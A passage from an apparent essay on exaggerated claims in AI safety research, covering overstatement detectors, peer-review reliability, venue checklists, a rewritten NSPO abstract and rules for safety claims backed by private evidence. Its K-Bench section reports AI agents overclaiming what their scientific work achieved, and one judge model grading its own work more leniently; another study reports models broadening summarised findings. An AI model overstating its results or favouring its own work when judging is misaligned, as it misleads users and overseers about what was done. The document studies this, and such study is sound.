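| "Observations suggest" that this movement is "one of several dynamics" | 0.1 |

The detector flagged "formally prove" because the evidence was experimental, and "consistent" because the experiments showed only a trend. It slightly penalized the third version for omitting a training setting that the effect depends on. Both strong words and missing conditions can therefore raise a score.

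Across the whole dataset, claims with higher scores contained more words such as "guaranteed", "fully" and "completely", as in the SafeSteer paper's phrase "fundamentally eliminates the alignment tax". They contained slightly fewer words such as "show" and "demonstrate".

However, the four versions differ in content as well as wording. The first is false, because there was no proof, and the last claims much less than the others. An author could apparently get a low score by claiming very little, which would make an abstract less useful but no more accurate.

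### How far to trust the scores

The labels come from language models, so the results in the table measure how well one model predicts the labels of others. In the only human check of the scores, two raters with PhD-level training each scored 30 claims. Agreement between the models and the raters was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. James and colleagues call this substantial, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

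The choice of papers also limits the findings. To avoid disputes between reviewers, the researchers kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. This may have excluded papers that reviewers disagreed about because of an exaggerated claim.

James and colleagues also set no score above which a claim counts as an overclaim, so they report no rate. Their figures on how much the peer reviews moved high, middling and low scores do allow a rough estimate of the distribution. About 40% of the scores that models gave before seeing a review were below 0.3, and about 10% were above 0.7. The second figure doesn't establish that one claim in ten is overstated, because there is no evidence that human experts draw the line at 0.7.

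It is also unclear how well RIGOURATE would handle the claims that matter most in safety abstracts. To check "better on every benchmark", a detector has to compare the method's score with every rival's on each benchmark, and the paper does not report separate results for claims of that kind.

### Do human reviewers notice?

No study seems to have measured how often peer reviewers object to an abstract that claims more than the paper's tables show. Indirect evidence suggests that how often they object depends a good deal on who reviews the paper.

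*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) analysed papers from the NeurIPS 2021 conference that two committees had reviewed. Of the points that one committee's reviewers raised, 34.3% also appeared in the other committee's reviews. For area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, the figure was 35.3%. If objections to overclaims follow the same pattern, a different set of reviewers would not raise about two out of three of them. A language model matched the points, and any match it missed would make the overlap look smaller than it was.

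Reviewers' objections can also be wrong. An automatic checker found that the papers contradicted 18.2% of the concrete points it judged. One reviewer, for example, wrongly said that a paper did not mention an earlier article. Points that both committees raised were no more reliable than the rest. Some of the reviewers may have been right at the time, though, because the checker used the final papers, which authors could revise after acceptance.

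In RIGOURATE, showing a model a peer review raised the overstatement score it gave by only 0.028 on average, with a median change of 0.005. This suggests that reviewers did not often point out exaggerations the models had missed. Low scores tended to rise and high ones to fall, which James and colleagues interpret as better calibration. But noisy scores tend to move towards the middle when measured again, so the reviews may have had even less effect than these figures suggest. The models may also have already noticed most of what the reviewers would have told them.

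### Do AI reviewers?

Comparing an abstract with a table is tedious and fairly mechanical, so AI should be well suited to it, but there is little direct evidence. The models that James and colleagues tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their results probably understate what a current model could do. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* reports that its automatic checker could really decide only concrete points. "Beats every rival on all seven benchmarks" is concrete, but "negligible loss of ability" is too vague to check unless the paper states a margin.

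Judging the quality of safety research is harder still. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher would prefer. A model wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them. The final test has 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested in August 2026, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The estimate for human researchers is 77%.

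The human figure is less impressive than it looks, because the test includes only pairs on which one researcher felt confident and saw a large difference in quality. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons. Discussing them and counting only confident judgments raised agreement to 68%.

The models also had biases that would matter in a reviewer. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on pairs that answered the same question, although there were only 18 such pairs.

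Baig and colleagues acknowledge a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which makes it hard to compare models. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal.

*TASTE* uses research proposals, which have no results, so it can't show whether a model would notice that an abstract misdescribes the paper's results table. A model with poor judgment about which research is worth doing might still be excellent at counting the benchmarks on which a method wins or loses.

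Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, similarly distinguishes between using AI to check that a paper is what it claims to be, for example that its citations exist and its code reproduces its numbers, and using AI to judge how valuable or credible the research is. Hullman considers AI well suited to the first use but argues that nobody has found signals reliable enough for the second. Of the 23 recent papers in Hullman's survey, at least six propose using AI to trace a paper's conclusions to its evidence. Checking a universal claim against a table is close to the first use, while ranking papers by an overstatement score would be closer to the second.

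### Does AI make the problem worse?

Some AI systems also exaggerate in what they write. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gave each of nine models 178 real requests from users of a scientific AI service, such as analysing a dataset or reviewing some papers. Three AI judges, two of which were also among the nine models tested, assessed each of the 1,602 results. They read a record of the work, opened the files it had produced and tagged any failures. Overclaiming was the most common tag, appearing in 31.4% of the assessments.

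The judges often disagreed about which results deserved it:

| Judges who tagged the result as overclaiming | Share of results |
|---|---|
| At least one | 54.4% |
| At least two | 26.9% |
| All three | 12.9% |

An author could therefore use the same data to report either that agents overclaim in more than half of their work or that they do so in about an eighth of it. No human scored any of the results, so nobody knows which figure is closer to what a scientist would find.

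The rate also varied between models, from 6.4% of assessments for GPT-5.6 Sol to 68.2% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the three judges, and it was the strictest overall but noticeably less strict with its own work. This can't explain the whole difference. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had tagged none of its own results and every result from Gemini 3.6 Flash, the other two judges would have averaged 9.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

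Overclaiming was not limited to the worst models. GPT-5.6 Luna overclaimed at a rate of 9.7% and Claude Opus 5 at 32.6%, although their overall scores were similar. Every model also scored higher for communication than for scientific accuracy, by an average of 1.1 points out of 10. Brueckner and colleagues did not have human scientists do the same tasks, so the results can't show that AI overclaims more than people do.

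There is a human comparison for summaries. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific and medical texts they were based on. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

- dropping the numbers or the group studied ("parental warmth is protective")
- changing the past tense to the present
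- turning a finding into a recommendation

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained at least one conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the summaries did when the prompt was a simple request and when it also asked the model to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
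| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. The abstract's range of 26% to 73% covers the three worst models and comes from subtracting the 20 original abstracts from totals like these.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of medical articles with human experts' summaries of the same articles. They write that the AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalizations, but the figure behind this, 4.85, is an odds ratio. Odds are the number of summaries with a broad generalization divided by the number without one, so an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when such generalizations are common. If 40% of the human summaries had contained one, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the AI summaries did, which is still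 a large difference but less than double the rate.

A broader conclusion can still be correct, and the researchers did not check whether the original evidence would have supported it. Newer models have since replaced all ten that were tested. Still, the study shows how the limits stated in a careful abstract can be dropped before its claims reach a reader. For example, "The method lowered attack success on four benchmarks" can become "the method makes models safer" with only a change of tense and the omission of a number.

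Scientific writing was becoming more confident before chatbots existed, so AI can't be the only cause. James and colleagues cite two studies that found that cautious wording declined, one of psychology papers from 1970 to 2016 and the other of research articles over 25 years.

### Why overstatement persists

The usual explanation for overstatement is that bold abstracts benefit their authors. Two studies that James and colleagues cite offer some support. Stavrova and co-authors found in 2025 that papers with promotional language in their abstracts receive more citations and public attention, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found in 2021 that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that replicated. Both findings are correlations, and the first could arise partly because authors write more boldly about better results. Neither shows that bold wording helps a paper get accepted,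 and Oh's count can't show this either because it leaves out rejected papers.

Oh also blames reviewers who routinely ask authors to compare their method with the latest state of the art, but gives no figures for how often they do. James and colleagues cite an analysis of OpenReview which found that even highly rated papers often receive requests for more experiments. That fits Oh's explanation, although reviewers can request more experiments without requiring the method to outperform others.

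Oh also suggests that readers tend to take "ranks first on this benchmark" as a claim of general superiority, which would leave careful authors with no neutral way to report a good result. This explanation is plausible but untested.

The last explanation is that conferences do not penalize overclaims. Oh again offers no measurements, but the low overlap between review committees suggests a fair chance that no reviewer will object to an overclaim. The NSPO paper, for example, appeared at ICLR with an abstract that overstated the paper's results.

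Oh concludes that individual authors can't change these habits and that conferences will have to act. The count of abstracts gives some reason to doubt this. Between 2021 and 2025, the share that mentioned the state of the art fell from 53% to 41% at CVPR and from 33% to 20% at ACL, and Oh mentions no rule that would explain the drop. Authors may have become more careful, or they may have switched to phrases the search didn't cover.

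Penalties would also have side effects. Hullman argues that any automatic check in peer review gives authors a reason to work on whatever it measures and neglect the rest. This is less of a worry than usual with overclaims, because the check is meant to improve wording. But if acceptance depended on a detector like RIGOURATE, authors could keep rewording and rechecking their drafts until the score was low enough, and the case study suggests that a vague claim would pass as easily as an accurate one.

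## What reviewers should ask for and authors should report

The main machine learning venues already expect a paper's claims to match its evidence. However, they rarely ask for anything specific enough to reveal that a method claimed to be generally superior did worse on some benchmark.

### What venues require now

NeurIPS required a checklist with every paper submitted in 2026 and rejects papers without one before review. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" to each question, justify each answer in a sentence or two, and publish the answers with the paper. The first question is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction "accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope". Under the guidelines, claims should match the results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalize. Authors may answer "no", but the conference warns that reviewers will not like it.

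Two later questions on the NeurIPS checklist also matter for superiority and preservation claims. Authors should discuss the scope of their claims, for example if they used only a few datasets or runs. They should also report error bars or significance tests, at least for the experiments behind their main claims, and say what variation the bars capture. The last instruction might have prompted Niu and colleagues to notice that the GSM8K column in the NSPO paper did not show variation between runs.

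The most important question in the *Acceptance Criteria* of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is whether "accurate and convincing evidence" supports a paper's claims. Reviewers answer yes or no and explain why. If the evidence falls short, authors can run more experiments or reduce the claims.

ICML told its 2026 reviewers to check that empirical claims follow from the results. Reviewers also rated each paper's soundness from 1 to 4, partly on whether the evidence supported its central claims. In 2025, ICML separately asked reviewers which claims were problematic and why. The 2026 form has no such question, so a reviewer can complete it without examining any particular claim.

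ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide includes "Does the paper support the claims?" among four key questions. One of its sample reviews includes a complaint about an "over-claim not supported by the results", though only as the tenth item in a list of imprecise passages. For the 2027 conference, ICLR requires authors to describe their use of AI and recommends a reproducibility statement, but its author guidelines have no equivalent of the NeurIPS question about claims.

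ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, gives reviewers the most detailed guidance. It lists common faults, each with a code that reviewers can cite:

- **R1:** misleading statistics, the best result from an unknown number of attempts, or poorly tuned rivals
- **R2:** claims broader than the sample, such as a claim about all language models based on models of one size
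- **R4:** misleading framing and overclaiming
- **R5:** missing or unsuitable tests of statistical significance
- **M1:** grading by a language model that nobody has checked
- **M4:** no good reason for the choice of models and benchmarks

ACL Rolling Review asks authors in its checklist to report the number of test items, even for well-known benchmarks, because a small difference may be meaningful on a large test but not on a small one. It also asks whether each result comes from a single run, an average or the best of several runs. The checklist has no question about whether the abstract matches the results.

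### Would these rules catch a losing benchmark?

Suppose an abstract claims that a method is better on all benchmarks, but the table shows a loss on one of them. Such a claim would break the rules or fall short of the criteria at all five venues:

| Venue | Who has to judge the claim | How the loss could come to light |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Authors, then reviewers | Authors compare the abstract with the table before answering "yes" |
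| TMLR | Reviewers | A reviewer checks the table before giving a yes or no |
| ICML | Reviewers | A reviewer checks the table before scoring soundness |
| ICLR | Reviewers | A reviewer checks the table before recommending a decision |
| ACL Rolling Review | Reviewers | A reviewer checks the table and cites R4 |

Every row depends on someone going through the results table, but none of the venues tells anyone to do so. The NeurIPS question comes closest because it mentions the abstract and is answered by the authors, who know the results best. But authors who believe their abstract will answer "yes" without counting anything. At ICLR, the question about claims did not prevent the overstatement in the NSPO abstract.

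Authors can also fill in checklists without thinking about the questions. ACL Rolling Review has seen authors answer "yes" to every question, including ones that did not apply to their work, and since December 2024 it may reject such papers without review. This policy deters careless answers, but reviewers can't tell from the checklist alone whether a "yes" to a question about claims is careless or honest.

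For each claim of superiority or preservation, a venue could ask authors how many comparisons the claim covers and in how many it fails. This would be hard to answer by rote because authors would have to count the cells in their tables, and a reviewer could check the count in minutes. NSPO's safety claim, for example, covers 112 comparisons, and the method did not win six of them. Its ability claim covers 14 scores, of which 8 fell, most of them slightly.

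It makes sense for authors to do this work because reviewers are short of time. ACL Rolling Review describes a "reviewing crisis", with about 17,000 submissions in May 2026 alone. If one reviewer spent half an hour checking each abstract, the total would be 8,500 hours. Many of those papers make no universal claims, but reviewers would still have to find the ones that do.

ICLR and ACL Rolling Review do not require reviewers to read appendices, so reviewers may miss evidence that appears only there. NeurIPS calls appendices "optional reading" and considers it inappropriate to put critical experiments in them. A paper that claims no loss of capability should therefore report its capability benchmark results in the main text, along with any exceptions to that claim.

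Authors who learn during review that their method loses on a benchmark can often still correct the abstract. For the 2027 conference, ICLR published its reviews on October 29, 2026 and let authors revise their papers, including the abstract, until November 11. Anyone with an account could post a public comment, so someone other than a reviewer could also have pointed out a loss in time for authors to correct the abstract.

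### Oh's recommendations

In *Position*, Oh makes separate recommendations to authors, reviewers and venues. None of them requires new experiments.

Authors whose gains are small or inconsistent should replace "state of the art" with wording such as "achieves lowest average error" or "ranks first on this benchmark". They should also give win rates and effect sizes, because even "ranks first" can be misread. Reviewers should ask whether the wording fits the reported numbers. For example, if a method loses on a substantial share of tasks, its authors should not write that it "significantly outperforms" other methods. Venues should add a question about wording to their reviewer guidelines and one about the robustness of conclusions to their submission checklists. Leaderboards should show win rates or confidence intervals next to the averages.

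Much of this is already policy. All five venues ask in some form whether the evidence supports the claims, and TMLR, ICLR and ACL Rolling Review tell reviewers not to reject a paper just because it doesn't set a new record. This suggests that general questions about claims are not enough. Oh writes that "awareness without enforcement changes nothing", but the recommendations call for prompts and better reporting, with no penalty for authors who ignore them. Win rates would probably help more than another general question, because they would show readers the losses.

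Oh also encourages reviewers to reconsider routine requests to "add more baselines", which can push authors to pursue small gains over other methods. But using fewer baselines makes it easier to leave out a strong one. ACL Rolling Review's rule deals with both problems by letting reviewers insist on an extra experiment only if the paper's claim depends on it. Otherwise, they can only suggest it. Authors therefore have to accept requests for more baselines if they claim to beat all existing methods, but not if they claim to beat three named ones.

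### What happened in medicine

Oh points to medicine, where researchers developed two standards for a similar problem. CONSORT is a checklist of what authors should report about a randomized trial, such as how they assigned patients to treatments. Under an extension for non-inferiority trials, authors should also state the margin and explain why they chose it. GRADE is a system for rating evidence, used mainly in reviews and treatment guidelines. Panels rate the quality of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, so they can recommend a treatment while admitting that the evidence is weak.

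According to Oh, both standards improved practice by requiring honest reporting of existing trials, but Oh gives no figures. The best-known evidence for CONSORT is a 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. For example, 45% of trials in endorsing journals adequately described how the researchers had concealed upcoming treatment assignments, compared with 22% in other journals. Journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and better journals may have been more likely to do so, which could explain part of the difference.

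The non-inferiority extension seems to have had limited success. In 2016, ten years after it appeared, Rehal and colleagues found that fewer than half of the non-inferiority trials they reviewed in major medical journals justified their margin.

Better reporting also didn't stop abstracts from overstating results. In 2010, when the CONSORT reporting checklist was over a decade old, Boutron and colleagues examined 72 trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcome. In 58% of them, the abstract's conclusion still presented the treatment in a misleadingly favourable way. A checklist can ensure that the numbers are in the paper, but someone still has to compare them with the abstract.

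GRADE's reasons for lowering the quality of evidence apply surprisingly well to safety papers:

| Reason in GRADE | Equivalent in a safety paper |
|---|---|
| Flaws in the studies | Poorly tuned rivals or an unchecked grader |
| Inconsistent results | Wins on some benchmarks or models and losses on others |
| Indirect evidence | Benchmarks that differ from real use |
| Imprecise results | Few test items or a single training run |
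| Publication bias | Benchmarks or settings left out after the results were known |

GRADE rates all the evidence on a question, usually from several studies, so it would suit a review of safety methods better than a single paper. But authors can easily adopt its main idea by stating separately how large an effect was and how sure they are of it.

### The least evidence for each wording

The following table gives the minimum evidence for five common claims, assuming each claim is about a method and not just one trained model.

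| Wording | Least evidence that supports it | What to add in the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| "Best average" | Every cell behind the average; equally tuned rivals; several training runs, unless the lead is far larger than the usual variation between runs | The lead over the next best method and the number of benchmarks won against it |
| "Better on most benchmarks" | Every cell; a list of benchmarks fixed before the results; equally tuned rivals; several training runs | Wins, ties and losses against each main rival |
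| "Better on all benchmarks tested" | All of the above, with a statistically significant win in every comparison | The number of benchmarks, models and rivals |
| "No loss beyond 2 points" | A margin fixed beforehand; item-by-item results for both models; a confidence interval inside the margin on every benchmark; several training runs; a base model that scores well above guessing | The margin and any benchmark where the method failed the test |
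| "Generally safer" | Attacks not used in training or selection, including ones that adapt to the model; an over-refusal test; several model families; a grader checked against human judgment | The exceptions and the reasons to expect similar results elsewhere |

The last claim is partly a prediction, which the evidence in the table makes reasonable but does not prove.

Item-by-item results are the most useful addition for the effort involved. Evaluation software usually records how a model did on each question, so authors mostly need only save and share the files. Readers can then use them to run a paired test. When answers to harmful requests are too dangerous to publish, authors can release a list that shows only which attacks succeeded.

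"Equally tuned" means each method got a similar search for good settings. Authors can report how many settings they tried for their own method and for each rival. ACL Rolling Review already asks for the results of such searches, and NeurIPS asks whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments needed, for example on failed attempts. Heavy computing on unreported experiments can be a sign that the published result is the best of many.

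Authors should evaluate all methods with the same grader and the same definition of a successful attack. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chouldechova and co-authors, who found that measurement choices often explain reported differences in attack success better than attack quality does. A score copied from a rival method's paper may therefore not be comparable with a new score.

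### What small research groups can afford

Repeated training is expensive, so a rule requiring it everywhere would favour large companies. The PolicyAlign experiment used five training-based methods on three models, which makes 15 training runs. Running each combination three times would take 45 runs.

A small group could repeat only the most important comparison. Running the new method and its closest rival two more times each on the smallest model would bring the total from 15 runs to 19. Three runs per method give only a rough estimate of the variation, which may differ on larger models, but they can show whether a 1-point lead is smaller than the usual difference between two runs.

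NeurIPS lets authors answer "no" to its question about error bars if producing them would take too much compute. This is reasonable, provided the authors also narrow their claim, as TMLR allows. With one training run, they can write that "the model trained with this method" did better and leave open whether another run would do the same.

The other requirements take little work. Authors can calculate the uncertainty from the choice of test items without rerunning anything. XSTest's over-refusal test has only 250 harmless prompts, and counting wins and losses takes a few minutes. Fixing a margin in advance takes no extra work, but authors need a dated record, such as a public preregistration, to show that they did it.

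### NSPO's abstract, rewritten

Niu and colleagues wrote that NSPO "outperforms existing methods by a large margin" on safety "without sacrificing accuracy on general tasks". A version that matches their tables might read:

> On seven safety benchmarks and two models, NSPO did better in 106 of 112 comparisons with eight other methods and had the lowest average attack success rate on both models. At least one other method was safer on SORRY-Bench with both models, on PKU-SafeRLHF with Llama3-8B and on AdvBench with Qwen2.5-7B. Of 14 ability scores, 13 rose or fell by less than 1 point. Llama3-8B's score on AlpacaEval, the only test of following instructions, fell by 2.9 points. The experiments did not measure over-refusal.

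The NSPO paper could say that a projection limits how much each update changes a layer's outputs on 1,000 sampled examples of general tasks, instead of saying that the researchers "theoretically prove" that NSPO preserves core capabilities.

If space is short, the first sentence and the two about ability matter most. The rewritten version includes no claim that NSPO caused no meaningful loss, because the paper defines no value for its tolerance. It also keeps the strongest result, 106 wins out of 112, which was missing from the original abstract.

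Some authors already mention exceptions in their abstracts, as the OPCT researchers did for safety awareness, though not for jailbreaks.

### Do careful papers lose out?

Oh argues that authors who hedge their conclusions are at a disadvantage against those who make bold claims. If so, an author who follows the table above risks being rejected while a less careful author is accepted.

NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, ICML says that authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for it, and ACL Rolling Review warns reviewers not to copy an author's stated limitations into their list of weaknesses. How well reviewers follow these instructions is unclear. A rule requiring every paper to report its losses would protect careful authors better, because their competitors would have to report theirs too.

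Precise claims differ from hedged ones. Readers learn almost nothing from a hedged claim like "may improve safety in some settings". "Won 106 of 112 comparisons" is precise and arguably more impressive than "by a large margin".

Too much caution can also mislead. Bowman (2022), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers in natural language processing often play down the field's successes, partly in reaction to hype, and that this has led to many false or misleading claims about what the best systems can't do. Bowman warns that such claims leave people less prepared for more powerful systems and damage researchers' credibility, which makes it harder for them to address present harms.

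Safety papers can underclaim too, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did when they reported "no evidence of capability degradation" for training that had clearly raised some scores. If a developer rejects a useful safety method because its authors understated its benefits, users get a less safe model. Critics who claim that safety training damages reasoning should provide the same item-by-item results and repeated runs as authors who claim it does no damage.

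### Claims whose evidence has to stay private

Some safety evidence is too dangerous to publish, such as a set of prompts that tests whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential safety claims are therefore often the hardest to check, and want NeurIPS to treat them according to who can see the evidence:

| Access to the evidence | What authors provide | What they may claim |
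|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules and the exact model version | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | The same material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, plus a public summary and reasons for what is withheld | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | A public explanation of why even confidential review is impossible | Background information only |

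Authors in the last group could still mention the test, but could not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

The proposal covers only claims that could influence regulation, standards or purchasing decisions and that concern highly capable general-purpose models. One criterion is whether a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Papers that test for certain dangerous capabilities also count, whatever the size of the model. An experiment like PolicyAlign's, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, would probably fall outside the proposal.

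For each claim, authors would list the evidence, who can see it and exactly what they tested. For example, a laboratory test of an early version of a model provides less evidence about the finished product with all its filters. Authors would also have to report the uncertainty of every numerical safety claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that the full list could take several hours to complete, but most authors would need only a few minutes to confirm that the rules don't apply to them.

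Such a list does not replace careful reading. Their own sample claim gives a proper confidence interval, but it says that training "reduces" a model's refusal rate on harmful prompts "from 71% to 94%", which is an increase.

Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss the real case of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. But Anthropic removed key parts from the public risk assessment, and many of its capability tests relied on internal methods, so outsiders could not repeat them. Outside evaluators who run their own tests can find problems that a company missed, but they can't confirm the company's results unless they also see its evidence. Anthropic's policy is to give external reviewers private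 versions of its risk reports, which is close to the controlled review that Vishwarupe and colleagues have in mind.

Few people are qualified to do confidential review, and many of them have ties to the companies they would be judging. Vishwarupe and colleagues would restrict the panel to unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI safety institutes, and exclude anyone who had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years. This would make an already small group smaller, and they suggest starting with at most five papers per conference.

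Companies could also avoid the rules by publishing safety claims on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the credibility of peer review, and that unwillingness to show the evidence even in confidence is informative. That may persuade some companies, but NeurIPS has no power over claims that are never submitted to it.

Any venue could start by limiting what authors may conclude from secret evidence, since this requires neither a panel nor a company's cooperation. If a company can't show its tests to anyone, its authors could still write that "the model scored below our internal threshold on a test that no outsider has seen", but not that "the model is safe to release".
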